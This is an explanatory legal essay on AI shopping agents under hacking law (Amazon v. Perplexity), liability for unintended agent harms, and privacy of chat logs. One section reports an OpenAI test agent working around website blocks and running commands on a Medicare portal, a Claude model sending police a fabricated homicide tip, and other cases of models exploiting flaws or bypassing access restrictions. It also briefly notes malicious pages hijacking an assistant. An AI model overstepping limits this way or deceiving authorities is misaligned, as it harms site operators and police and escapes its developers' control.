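The appeals judges seemed unconvinced by Perplexity when they heard the case in June. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity's Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026) describes them as skeptical, and as struggling to fit either side's arguments to a statute from 1986. On August 4 they ruled for Perplexity anyway. Judge Milan Smith's opinion vacated the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had accessed its computers at all. As Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) and Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, set it out, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

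1. To access a computer is to enter it, or to enter a particular part of it. This is the definition from *Van Buren*.
2. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon's servers. Perplexity's servers communicate only with the user's computer.
3. The act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person. However advanced the Assistant is, it is "a tool, not a person", so it cannot be the one who accesses Amazon.
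4. The user is therefore the one who accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help.
5. If the act is ambiguous, the rule of lenity applies. Courts read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favor, and the CFAA has the same meaning in a civil suit as in a prosecution.

Smith added that Amazon's reading could make customers criminals too, for conspiring with Perplexity or helping it.

The third step, that the Assistant is not a person, is the most quoted, but it does little to help Perplexity. It rules out only the Assistant as the one who accessed Amazon. Companies count as persons under the definition Smith cited, so Perplexity could have accessed Amazon with a tool, just as a burglar enters a house with a crowbar. The argument for Perplexity depends on the second step, that its servers never contacted Amazon's.

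Whose machine made the visit can't be the whole test either, and who asked for the visit seems to matter at least as much. A criminal who takes over a thousand home computers and uses them to break into a bank may never connect to the bank directly, but it would be absurd to hold that the computers' owners broke in and the criminal did not. Those owners did not ask for the break-in, unlike Comet's users, who asked for printer paper.

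Amazon also sued under California's computer crime statute, which is broader because it covers a person who causes access as well as one who gains it. Perplexity's servers tell the browser where to click, which seems to be a way of causing access. The panel held that the claim failed because the user was the one who accessed Amazon or caused the access. This is the least convincing part of the ruling, since two parties can cause the same access.

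Smith did not overrule *Power Ventures*, and a three-judge panel normally can't overrule an earlier panel. He pointed out that the 2016 court had spent most of its opinion on authorization and had assumed that Power accessed Facebook. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) adds that the panel also considered a case about BrandTotal, whose browser extension passively collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant does more than that extension, but in both cases the company's own servers did not connect to the website's.

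The panel limited its ruling to the two computer statutes and the evidence so far. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," Smith wrote. The panel left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. Because it found no access, it did not decide whether Perplexity had authorization. Smith also declined to decide whether a company might control its agent so closely that the company itself enters the website's servers. A footnote preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service for users.

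On August 18 Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which AI agents enter secure systems, as quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), so the panel's ruling stands. The ruling is only a prediction about who will probably win, and the suit continues before the trial court, as ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) explains.

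### Who accesses the store when the facts change

Suppose the customer who wants printer paper instead uses an agent that runs in the provider's data center, much as OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already works on its own virtual computer. The provider's machines would then contact Amazon directly, and on the panel's reasoning the provider would probably be the one accessing the store. If Amazon had sent a letter, *Power Ventures* would apply and the provider could lose, even though the customer's request and the order Amazon received would be the same.

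Even this is not certain. In a comment on McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman points to a copyright case about Cablevision, a cable company that let customers record programs on machines it ran for them. The court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. By the same logic, someone who rents a computer in a data center and shops from it is the one shopping.

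Law firms are already telling developers to keep their servers from connecting to other people's websites. There is some reason to run an agent on the customer's own computer instead, since the password can stay there. But it would be odd if the same task were lawful or a federal crime depending on where the software runs, which the customer may not know.

In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, Wu (2026) proposes asking whose purposes the agent was serving. The idea comes from agency law, which holds an employer liable for what an employee does on the job but not for what the employee does for private reasons. A provider would be presumed to share its customer's permission to use a website, wherever the provider's servers were, until the website showed that the provider had used a visit for its own purposes. For example, a provider's agent could log in to Amazon to buy paper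 for a customer, but Amazon could overcome the presumption by showing that the agent had also copied its prices for a rival catalog.

This is a better test than the location of the connection, but it is hard for a website to apply. Its operator sees the requests that reach its servers, not the instruction behind them, and a provider can easily carry out the instruction and also keep a copy of what it saw. Wu responds that the operator can examine the requests and get the rest of the evidence from the provider in a lawsuit. That may work for Amazon, but a small shop is unlikely to sue to find out whether it has a case.

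Suppose the customer gives the agent only a broad goal, such as keeping an office supplied for under $200 a month. The customer may never have thought of Amazon. The act requires intentional access, and it is a little strained to say that someone intentionally entered a store they did not know the agent would visit. The provider did not know about the visit either, and the agent is a tool. Arguably, people who send out a buyer with a budget intend whatever visits the errand requires, in which case the customer is still the one who accesses the store. But the panel noted that the Assistant relies on both the user's direction and instructions from Perplexity's servers. The less the user directs the agent, the more those instructions matter, and the closer the case comes to the question of control that Smith left open.

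Under the panel's reasoning, a customer who runs a thousand agents has accessed the store a thousand times, each time with permission. That answer is clear but not much use, because it ignores the load on the store's servers. If each agent opened a page every ten seconds, together they would load 8.64 million pages a day, about 86 times as many as Bidder's Edge requested from eBay each day. That traffic would hardly affect Amazon, but it might take a small shop offline.

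A similar dispute arose over concert tickets. A company called RMG supplied ticket brokers with software that quickly bought scarce tickets, and it relayed their requests through many internet addresses to make them harder to block. Ticketmaster won against RMG in 2007 on several legal theories. Goldman asks whether the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would now leave Ticketmaster with claims only against the brokers, or whether RMG's defeat suggests that Amazon should win against Perplexity on other grounds. In 2016 Congress specifically banned bypassing the controls that ticket sites use to enforce purchase limits.

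The remaining variation is an agent that gets past a block, which Amazon says happened in August 2025. The panel did not have to decide whether that made the access unauthorized. In *Power Ventures* the Ninth Circuit had refused to excuse "technological gamesmanship" after a website withdrew permission. Wu argues that Amazon's block was different because it was aimed at the software, and the customers' logins were still valid. On this view Amazon had restricted how customers could use their access but had not revoked it.

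Amazon could revoke customers' permission by closing the accounts of those who use the Assistant. A customer who found a way back in would then have no permission, and on the panel's reasoning the customer would be the one accessing Amazon. So a ruling meant partly to protect shoppers from criminal liability leaves them as the only people against whom a store can easily use the act. It also matters whether a person decided to get past the block, as Perplexity's programmers would if they wrote the workaround. The case is harder when an agent finds its own way around, against its instructions.

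### One person per visit

Before AI agents existed, people who wrote a website's rules could assume that one person was behind each visit to an account. They could therefore expect that the number of visits would be limited, that someone would see the advertisements, and that software working at machine speed was probably malicious. They did not have to write any of this into the terms.

Part of the earlier pattern recurs, with the customer's time as the unwritten limit, but the rest does not quite fit *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Congress passed the CFAA to stop people from breaking into computers, and customers who send software into their own accounts are not breaking in, so the panel's result is consistent with the statute's purpose. Amazon's way of making money from shoppers has stopped working, but the statute was never meant to protect it.

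The number of visits has also not been the problem with Comet so far, since one agent buying paper for one customer may load fewer pages than the customer would have. The thousand agents are a better example of a legal category failing because something became cheap. The act treats access as either authorized or not, so a store cannot object under it that there has been too much.

### What could do the job instead

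The Ninth Circuit left stores several other ways to deal with agents, and legislators could add more. These options affect stores, shoppers, competing shops and companies that make rival shopping agents differently.

| Measure | Platforms such as Amazon | Users | Rival sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms that bind account holders | Easy to write, but the store has to act against its own customers | Can lose an account for using a browser feature | A dominant store can shut out tools that send shoppers elsewhere |
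| Mandatory identification of agents | Can separate agents from people and investigate fraud | Fine, unless the store then blocks agents or charges them more | Depends on whether the store must treat its own and others' agents alike |
| Rate limits | Protect servers and scarce stock, but not advertising | Ordinary shoppers would notice nothing | Can still compare prices, more slowly |
| Tort claims | Can reach the agent's provider, but need proof of harm | Mostly unaffected | Small companies face expensive and unpredictable suits |

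Contract is a much stronger tool against AI agents than it was against scrapers. Bright Data could avoid Meta's terms by staying logged out, but an agent that places an order in a customer's account has to be logged in. Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) bind the customer, household members, and anyone else who uses the account. But if Amazon enforced them, it would be punishing people who want to buy things from it. Wu found no sign that Amazon had closed any account for using the Assistant, although its terms allow it to.

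Another question is whether a store should be able to ban agents just by adding a sentence to its terms. Price comparison helps shoppers and cheaper shops, but a store with more than 300 million customers has an obvious reason to prefer that its customers not compare prices. A ban written for security can have the same wording as one written to prevent comparison shopping. Amazon's security concerns had some basis, since researchers had reported that malicious web pages could hijack Comet's Assistant, but the panel did not find those concerns a convincing reason for the injunction.

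Requiring agents to identify themselves seems a modest demand, and a store that can't tell agents from people will find it hard to investigate a fraudulent order. But Amazon's terms also require agents to leave on request, so an agent that identifies itself makes it easier for Amazon to block it. Any programmer can also change the user-agent string, so a rule that depends on it will mostly catch agents that identify themselves honestly.

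Such rules could also apply to Amazon's own agents. Its "Buy for Me" feature buys products for customers from other companies' websites, and Wu cites a report that some brands were upset to find their goods included without permission. Amazon also runs a program that fetches web pages to answer customers' questions. The program identifies itself, but Amazon tells site owners that it may not follow every instruction in robots.txt because a user can start the visit, which is close to Perplexity's argument.

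Identification would be more useful if it showed whom the agent is working for. Wu reports that payment networks have begun to check that the customer has authorized an agent, and that OpenAI and Stripe have published a standard that lets merchants sell through agents while remaining the seller. A store that knows an order is genuine has less reason to care which company wrote the software. But these systems depend on stores choosing to take part. Compulsory identification would be fair to rival sellers only if the law also barred stores from turning away an agent merely because a competitor made it. Courts are badly placed to invent that rule, so a legislature would have to make it.

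Tort law has the advantage that it can reach the provider. A store might claim that Perplexity induced customers to break their contracts, or that the Assistant interfered with its servers. The interference claim would probably fail in California for the same reason Intel's did, unless the agents slowed the servers down. The contract claim is more promising, but it would make the provider's liability depend on whatever the store put in its terms.

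Rate limits are the least ambitious option, and probably the best answer to the customer with a thousand agents. A store that allows each account sixty pages a minute doesn't need to know whether a person, one agent or a thousand agents are using an account, or whose computer the requests come from. Customers could open more accounts, so the store would have to check for that. It would also have to accept the traffic from a provider whose million customers each stayed within the limit, but those customers would be people who wanted to shop there.

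## Harm by AI agents that no person intended

Shoppers had asked Comet's Assistant to do what it did on Amazon. Agents also do harmful things that nobody asked for, and the law handles these badly because legislators defined hacking, fraud and false reporting by what a person intended. Prosecutors have to prove that a hacker meant to get in, that a swindler meant to deceive, or that someone who gave the police a tip knew it was false. This requirement protects people who make honest mistakes. Before AI agents, it let few culprits escape, because a person had nearly always thought of the break-in or the lie to the police and carried it out.

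### Two incidents in the summer of 2026

On June 18, 2026, researchers at OpenAI had an internal model look up public spending on medicines. Websites repeatedly blocked it, and it looked for ways around the blocks, Anthony Albanese said in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). The model lacked the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents the government gave to parliament. After failing to get unpublished data from a national health institute, the agent turned to a portal where Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, publishes statistics. It found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found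 no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

In the second incident, a month later, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false homicide tip. Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and perform them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. One page about an unsolved homicide had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the killer. The police system flagged the message as spam, and nobody investigated it.

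| | OpenAI and the Medicare portal | Anthropic and the Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | June 18 | July 18 |
| Company found it | By August 12 | September 28 |
| Company told the agency | September 10 | October 7 |
| From incident to notice | 84 days | 81 days |

OpenAI reported the breach by emailing an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff read the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation first, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), and it later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologizes for both the access and its response. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip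 to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the Philadelphia police called their own wait "unacceptable".

Besides the false tip, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) discloses other cases, including some in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server or worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It considered the real-world impact minimal.

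### The Medicare breach under hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act could apply to the Medicare breach, since the statute covers foreign computers whose use affects American commerce or communication. OpenAI ran the agent for its own research, so it could not argue, as Perplexity did, that a customer was the visitor. Making a server run commands also goes well beyond reading a public page, which the Ninth Circuit allowed in *hiQ*.

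The obstacle is that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes only someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorization. Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in 1986 so that the act would not cover people who opened someone else's files by accident. OpenAI's researchers intended the agent to go online, but nothing public suggests that they intended it to break into any computer.

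A company's intent normally has to come from someone who works for it. American courts sometimes add together what several employees knew, but they have been much less willing to piece together an intention that no single employee had. Prosecutors can also argue willful blindness, meaning that the defendant believed something was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. That argument would be weak for the June Medicare breach, because OpenAI found it while checking old runs after one of its agents broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, in July. It would be stronger against a company that already knew its agents broke into other systems and left them running without checking. Services Australia would also have trouble proving intent in a civil suit.

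Australian criminal law is more flexible about companies. Unauthorized access to restricted data is an offense only if the offender intends the access and knows that it is unauthorized, but a corporate culture that encouraged or tolerated lawbreaking can take the place of an individual's intent. An employee, agent or officer of the company must still have committed the physical act, and software is probably none of these. When a reporter asked Albanese in November whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

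The same requirement applies to the false tip. Pennsylvania makes it an offense to pretend to give the police information about a crime while knowing that you have none. Claude's message fits that description, except that no person knew about it until Anthropic's staff found out seventy-two days later.

### Negligence and product liability

A negligence claim does not require intent. Services Australia would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused damage. It could make a decent case that OpenAI was careless, since OpenAI let an agent without the usual safeguards use the open internet and apparently did not notice the break-in for weeks.

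Damage is harder to show. The agent left one small file behind, and the main loss was the time staff spent investigating and repairing the flaw, which had been there before the agent arrived. Courts in common-law countries are reluctant to award damages for financial losses caused by negligence when there is no injury or property damage. Product liability, which can make the seller of a defective product pay even if the seller was careful, wouldn't help either, because OpenAI had not sold the model to anyone.

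### Why employers' liability does not carry over

A human research assistant at OpenAI who had broken into the portal to finish an assigned report would have committed a crime. As the employer, OpenAI would probably also have been liable for any harm, however well it had supervised the assistant. Under this rule, a victim does not have to find out what went on inside the company.

The rule does not fit software. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the law on acting for others, defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. A "person" here is anyone or anything, including a company, that can hold legal rights and owe legal duties. Under one of the Restatement's comments, a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense and is only an instrument of whoever uses it, even if it malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated.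 The Ninth Circuit took a similar view when it called Comet's Assistant "a tool, not a person".

An employer is also liable only if the employee committed a tort, and a program cannot commit one because it owes nobody a duty. Someone who uses a tool is generally liable only for their own carelessness. A company that replaces an employee with an AI agent may therefore become less liable for the same conduct, which is hard to defend. Courts usually justify employers' liability on the grounds that a business should pay for the accidents its work typically causes and is well placed to prevent them. Both reasons apply at least as well to a company that runs its own agents. A court could extend the rule by analogy without deciding that software is a person, though none appears to have done so yet.

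### Contracts made by machines

Contract law solved its version of this problem in 1999 with the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that every state except New York has adopted. The act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts without a person's review. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or looked at the terms. If a customer's agent orders the wrong printer paper, the customer will usually have to pay for it. The act lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's machine, but people whose own machine makes the mistake have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

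The drafters explained that an electronic agent is a tool, and that a tool's user is generally responsible for the results. They also foresaw that programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to courts to adapt the definition.

Section 14 shows that lawmakers can make someone responsible for a machine's act even if no one intended that particular act. But it works partly because businesses that set up ordering systems want the orders to be binding, whereas nobody wants to be liable for an agent's break-in. Section 14 also covers only contracts. If the customer's agent hacked the store's pricing system to get a discount, the customer might owe the price of the paper, but section 14 would not make them liable for the hacking.

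### Is there a gap in liability?

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin warn in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that companies could escape liability by using AI where the law depends on intent. They propose that courts apply an objective standard, either attributing to the program the intentions a person acting that way would have had or asking what a reasonable person would have done. By this standard, Claude's message would count as a lie because a person who sent it would have been lying.

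One reply is that existing law can already hold the people and companies behind an AI system liable. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after traveling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, without asking whether anyone had meant to mislead the passenger. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against Character.AI, whose chatbot had exchanged messages with a boy who killed himself. If an agent emptied a customer's bank account or crashed a hospital's computers, a lawyer could easily find someone to sue.

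This reply works well when the harm is serious and the victim is identifiable. Intent still matters for punishment, but compensation does not have to depend on it. The reply is much weaker when each victim loses very little.

### A million false tips

Suppose the Philadelphia tip had got past the spam filter and taken an officer ten minutes to dismiss. At $50 an hour, the rate Bankston and Soltani used for an FBI agent, that time would cost about $8. A million such tips would waste $8.3 million, or eighty years of full-time work. If they were spread evenly over the roughly 18,000 US law enforcement agencies, each would lose about nine hours, worth $460.

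No police department would hire a lawyer over $460, and a civil claim for hacking normally requires losses of $5,000. In many states, a city also can't make a careless person pay for ordinary public services such as police work. Under negligence law, a company that could have prevented $8.3 million of harm for $1 million should in principle have done so, but there is nobody to bring the claim. A class action, in which one plaintiff sues on behalf of many, would meet the same limits on financial losses and public services, and the tips might come from agents belonging to many companies. A prosecutor would still have to show that someone knew the tips were false.

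The law on false reports never had to deal with this. A person who spent five minutes on each tip would have to work full time for about forty years to send a million, and would risk prosecution every time. The need for a willing person limited the number of false tips, much as the price of a surveillance team limited tracking. Nobody has reported a million false tips from agents, but the number of agent runs is already large. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", as Information Age quotes the company. If one run in ten million did something harmful, a billion runs would include a hundred harmful ones.

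Congress dealt with a similar problem in the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, after automatic dialing made sales calls almost free. The act lets people claim $500 for an unlawful call without showing that they lost money or that the caller meant to break the law. This made small harms worth suing over, but Americans still get many illegal robocalls, partly because the callers are hard to identify. Agents could be just as hard to trace. The Philadelphia police, for example, learned where their tip had come from because Anthropic told them.

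### Strict liability for deployers

One proposal is to hold whoever deploys an agent liable for the harm it does, however careful they were. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil (2024) argues for treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that traditionally covers activities such as blasting. Victims would not need to prove what went wrong inside a system they can't examine, and companies would have a reason to take precautions that no court had thought of.

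Critics object that buying office supplies is nothing like blasting, and that strict liability would discourage useful agents along with dangerous ones. It could also fall on the wrong person. The customer who asked for printer paper deployed the agent, but only the company that built it could have prevented it from hacking the store. In the Medicare case, OpenAI both built and deployed the agent. Under strict liability, Services Australia would not have had to prove carelessness, but it would still have had to prove a kind of damage that courts compensate, so strict liability would not help with the million tips either.

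Australian officials have suggested a new "failure to prevent" offense, under which a company would commit a crime if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Australia adopted the same approach to foreign bribery in 2024. A prosecutor wouldn't have to find an employee who intended the harm. Tony Burke, the cybersecurity minister, wanted to rule out the argument that someone "didn't know the computer was loaded". But nobody has settled which steps are reasonable for systems that keep surprising their developers, so early cases would depend heavily on expert witnesses.

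### Duties to log and report

In both incidents, only the company could have known what had happened. Logging and reporting rules would address this. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, a report on the Medicare breach by the prime minister's department (PM&C), notes that developers can best see how their models behave. It recommends that the government consider requiring AI safety incidents to be reported within a fixed time.

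The effect of a reporting deadline would depend on when the clock started. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia after finding the breach, while Anthropic told the police nine days after finding the false tip. OpenAI would have missed a fifteen-day limit running from discovery and Anthropic would have met it, even though the two agencies waited almost equally long to be told. Such a limit would also benefit companies that did not look for incidents. A duty to keep logs and search them regularly would remove that advantage, but it would place some burden on small developers and reduce the privacy of users whose requests were logged.

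Governments would also have to read the reports, and if companies had to report every odd form submission, a serious case could easily get lost among trivial ones. The review found that Australia's procedures worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognize an incident like this one. Officials had also sorted threats by intent.

### Law-following AI

Liability and reporting rules apply after the harm is done. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that developers design agents to refuse to break the law, even when their users order them to. The law would give agents duties but not rights, so a court could find that an agent had broken the law without treating it as a full legal person. Part of the reasoning is that governments and criminals have always needed people to carry out illegal orders, and some of those people refused, a check that obedient agents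 would remove.

The Philadelphia case supports the idea. Anthropic had given its model a list of forbidden actions, but the list did not cover the false tip. A general disposition to obey the law might have ruled it out even though no one had anticipated it.

There are several objections to requiring AI agents to obey the law. An agent can't work out whether it is committing a crime that requires intent until someone decides what counts as its intent, and the Ayres and Balkin approach would be one way to do that. Some laws are unjust, and many are unclear, including the CFAA itself. People also rely on the freedom to break minor rules, as drivers do with speed limits, and agents that never did so would enforce those rules more strictly than legislatures expected. O'Keefe and colleagues answer much of this by limiting the duty to a core set of important laws, but a rule against trivial false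 tips might then fall outside it. The most serious objection is probably that developers do not yet know how to make agents obey reliably, and a legal duty to do so would not solve that problem.

### What lawmakers and courts had adopted

By early December 2026, lawmakers had adopted pieces of these proposals. Since January, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Plaintiffs must still prove the rest of their case, including damage. Another California law requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within fifteen days of discovery, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The law defines these incidents mostly by death, injury or a risk of catastrophe, so neither of the summer's incidents would likely qualify.

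In the European Union, a 2024 directive treats software as a product under product liability law. The directive applies to products sold after December 9, 2026. It lets individuals claim compensation for injury, property damage and loss of personal data files, so a government agency in Services Australia's position could not use it. The European Commission abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

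No court appears to have decided who is liable when an agent breaks into a computer without anyone telling it to. *Amazon v. Perplexity* concerned visits that customers had requested.

Britain and Australia had plans to address unintended harm by AI agents. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, told Parliament that the government must prepare for serious incidents in which agents act beyond their instructions. A week later, the government tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would help it learn how AI incidents happen, with detailed rules to follow after consultation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed liability and mandatory incident reporting among the gaps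 in British law.

Australia has gone further, though so far only in announced plans. On November 10 the government accepted all eighteen of the review's recommendations and announced a dedicated AI regulator with power to penalize companies that do not report cybersecurity incidents rapidly. On criminal law, however, the review recommended only that the government consider options, including the failure-to-prevent offense. The government expects to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

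## Conversations and records held by AI assistants

A company that logs what its AI agents do also records what its customers wanted. When a customer asks an assistant to find printer paper, the provider may hold the request, any uploaded files, the replies, notes saved from earlier conversations, and a list of the pages the assistant opened and the buttons it pressed. If the assistant can read the customer's email and calendar, parts of those can end up in the log too.

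Before AI assistants, most of what people now tell them was never recorded. People worked through a worry in their heads, with a friend or in a notebook, and police generally needed a warrant to get the notebook. An assistant records everything as a side effect of working. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, adds that a model is more useful the more it can remember, so providers improve their product by keeping a fuller account of each user's life.

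A provider's policies partly determine what the police can get from it. OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives US law enforcement the content of conversations. xAI, which makes the Grok models, also mentions subpoenas and court orders in its policy. Anthropic's privacy policy of February 2025 allowed it to train on conversations and to disclose personal data in connection with disputes or litigation, even without a subpoena. OpenAI reported only 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024, but that was twice as many as in the first half.

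### *Chatrie*'s reasons applied to a chat log

*Chatrie* concerned phone location data. Best Lawyers warns that the decision does not by itself give anyone a Fourth Amendment interest in a prompt, and that *Warshak*, which concerned email, is the better authority. But *Warshak* binds only the federal courts of one circuit, so the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Chatrie* still matters.

One reason was that the records were revealing. A location log can show that someone visited a psychiatrist, while a chat log may contain what the person would have told the psychiatrist. Many conversations are trivial, but under Kagan's reasoning that does not matter.

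Another was that users regard Location History as their own, like a journal. The comparison fits a chat log at least as well, because people go back to old conversations, continue them and delete them, and they wrote half of the text themselves, whereas Google compiled the location records. Gorsuch's property argument could also apply if the provider's terms give users similar control.

The comparison with web searches is less helpful to users. Alito thought that search histories still fall "squarely within the third-party doctrine", and a prompt is in many ways a long search query. But Daniel Solove, writing on TeachPrivacy (2026), reads the majority as suggesting that the doctrine may no longer apply where records exhaustively chronicle a life, where the service is indispensable, or where people see the data as theirs. Chat logs probably meet the last condition, and a heavy user's logs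 may meet the first. Assistants are less clearly indispensable, though Kagan refused to make protection depend on how many people use a service.

### Whether a program's reading counts as sharing

Kagan's remaining reason was that people do not share their location with Google in the normal sense, which she described as "wanting a third party to see or use it". People don't turn on Location History so that Google will look at their location, but they do want an assistant to read the questions they type.

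The government could make a good argument that the third-party doctrine covers conversations with an AI assistant. The email provider in *Warshak* was only an intermediary, but a prompt goes only to the provider. It also shouldn't matter that a program reads the prompt, since the phone company's switches in *Smith* were automatic too. The company may also have staff review some conversations, train its next model on them, or report a user to the police.

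Users can reply that someone who asks for help with a divorce wants a program to process the words, and does not want the company's employees to learn about the marriage. Google's programs also processed Location History, to recommend places and predict commutes. Alito stressed that Google could use the data for advertising too, but the majority still found no real sharing. Spam filters scan every email, and nobody thinks this ends email's protection. The phone company in *Smith* could have listened to the calls, yet *Katz* protects what callers say.

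Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, distinguish a company that someone wants to inform from one that merely looks after their data. An assistant's provider has features of both but is closer to the second. The user needs the program to have their words long enough to answer, and gains nothing if a person at the company reads them.

Human review of conversations makes it harder to argue that users keep their privacy from the police. A company's right to check conversations for misuse seems similar to a landlord's right to come in and fix the boiler, which does not end a tenant's privacy from the police. But the court in *Warshak* allowed that a provider might defeat its customers' expectation of privacy by announcing that it would audit and monitor their email, and AI companies do announce that they monitor for misuse. Even a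 user who keeps that expectation is not protected when the company reports them on its own initiative, because the company is not then acting for the government.

### The 1986 statute

An AI assistant resembles both kinds of service covered by the Stored Communications Act, part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. An "electronic communication service" lets people send and receive messages. A "remote computing service" offers storage or processing to the public, which in 1986 often meant handling data for firms without big computers of their own.

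Pfefferkorn argues that prompts and replies are the "contents" of communications under the Stored Communications Act. Courts have treated exchanges between a browser and a website as electronic communications for over twenty years, though only a machine is at the other end. Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, reach the same conclusion from the act's legislative history. Which of the act's two kinds of service an assistant is remains harder to say. In the only public federal warrant application directed at OpenAI, the agent cited the provisions for both kinds without choosing between them.

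The choice matters because each definition leaves gaps:

- The act's warrant rule for communication services covers messages in "electronic storage", meaning temporary storage on the way to the recipient or a backup copy. A conversation that someone leaves on the server to continue next week is arguably neither.
- The rules for remote computing services apply only if the provider may not access the content for any purpose beyond storage and processing. A company whose terms let it train on conversations may fail that condition. Even where the rules apply, the act itself lets investigators use a subpoena, with notice to the customer.
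- The act treats records about a customer less strictly than contents. An agent's log of which sites it opened, and when, could count as either.

*From Prompt to Production*, in Colorado Lawyer, explains that the act also bars providers from giving the contents of communications to private litigants. If chats fall outside the act's definitions, they lose that protection as well. Pell and Salgado would replace the exceptions with a single warrant rule for content.

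Legal categories fit even less well when AI assistants act as agents. The police can subpoena a store's record that a customer bought printer paper. An agent's log of the same purchase may also show the customer's budget, the cheaper brand the agent rejected, and the email it read to find the delivery address. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* describes a panel that thought agents and plug-ins could weaken a user's claim to privacy because they pass information to other companies. But an agent that could not pass on information would be of little use, and Kagan was unwilling to withdraw protection from people for using the services on their phones.

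### Court orders against OpenAI

Copyright litigation has exposed far more conversations than criminal investigations are known to have. The *New York Times* and other publishers sued OpenAI and wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered the company to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including logs of chats that users had deleted. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that this meant keeping hundreds of millions of people's most sensitive conversations in case some contained *Times* material.

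Aidan Hunt, a ChatGPT user, tried to intervene, calling the order a mass surveillance program. According to *Judge denies creating “mass surveillance program” harming all ChatGPT users*, Hunt pointed out that saving only the replies gave little protection, because a reply often restates the question. Wang denied his request. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended that September, but Wang later ordered the company to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Judge Sidney Stein upheld that order on January 5, 2026.

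Deletion is the kind of structural protection Surden describes, and a judge in a civil case suspended it for people who had nothing to do with the dispute. Removing names protects privacy less in conversations than in most records, because people describe their jobs, families and illnesses in the text. The orders did not settle whether a litigant could get a named user's conversations from OpenAI.

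### *Heppner* and the rulings on privilege

Federal prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a company executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. Once he knew he was a target, Heppner used Claude to work out what he might argue. His lawyers had not suggested this, but he later shared the results with them. FBI agents who searched his home found about thirty-one documents recording these exchanges.

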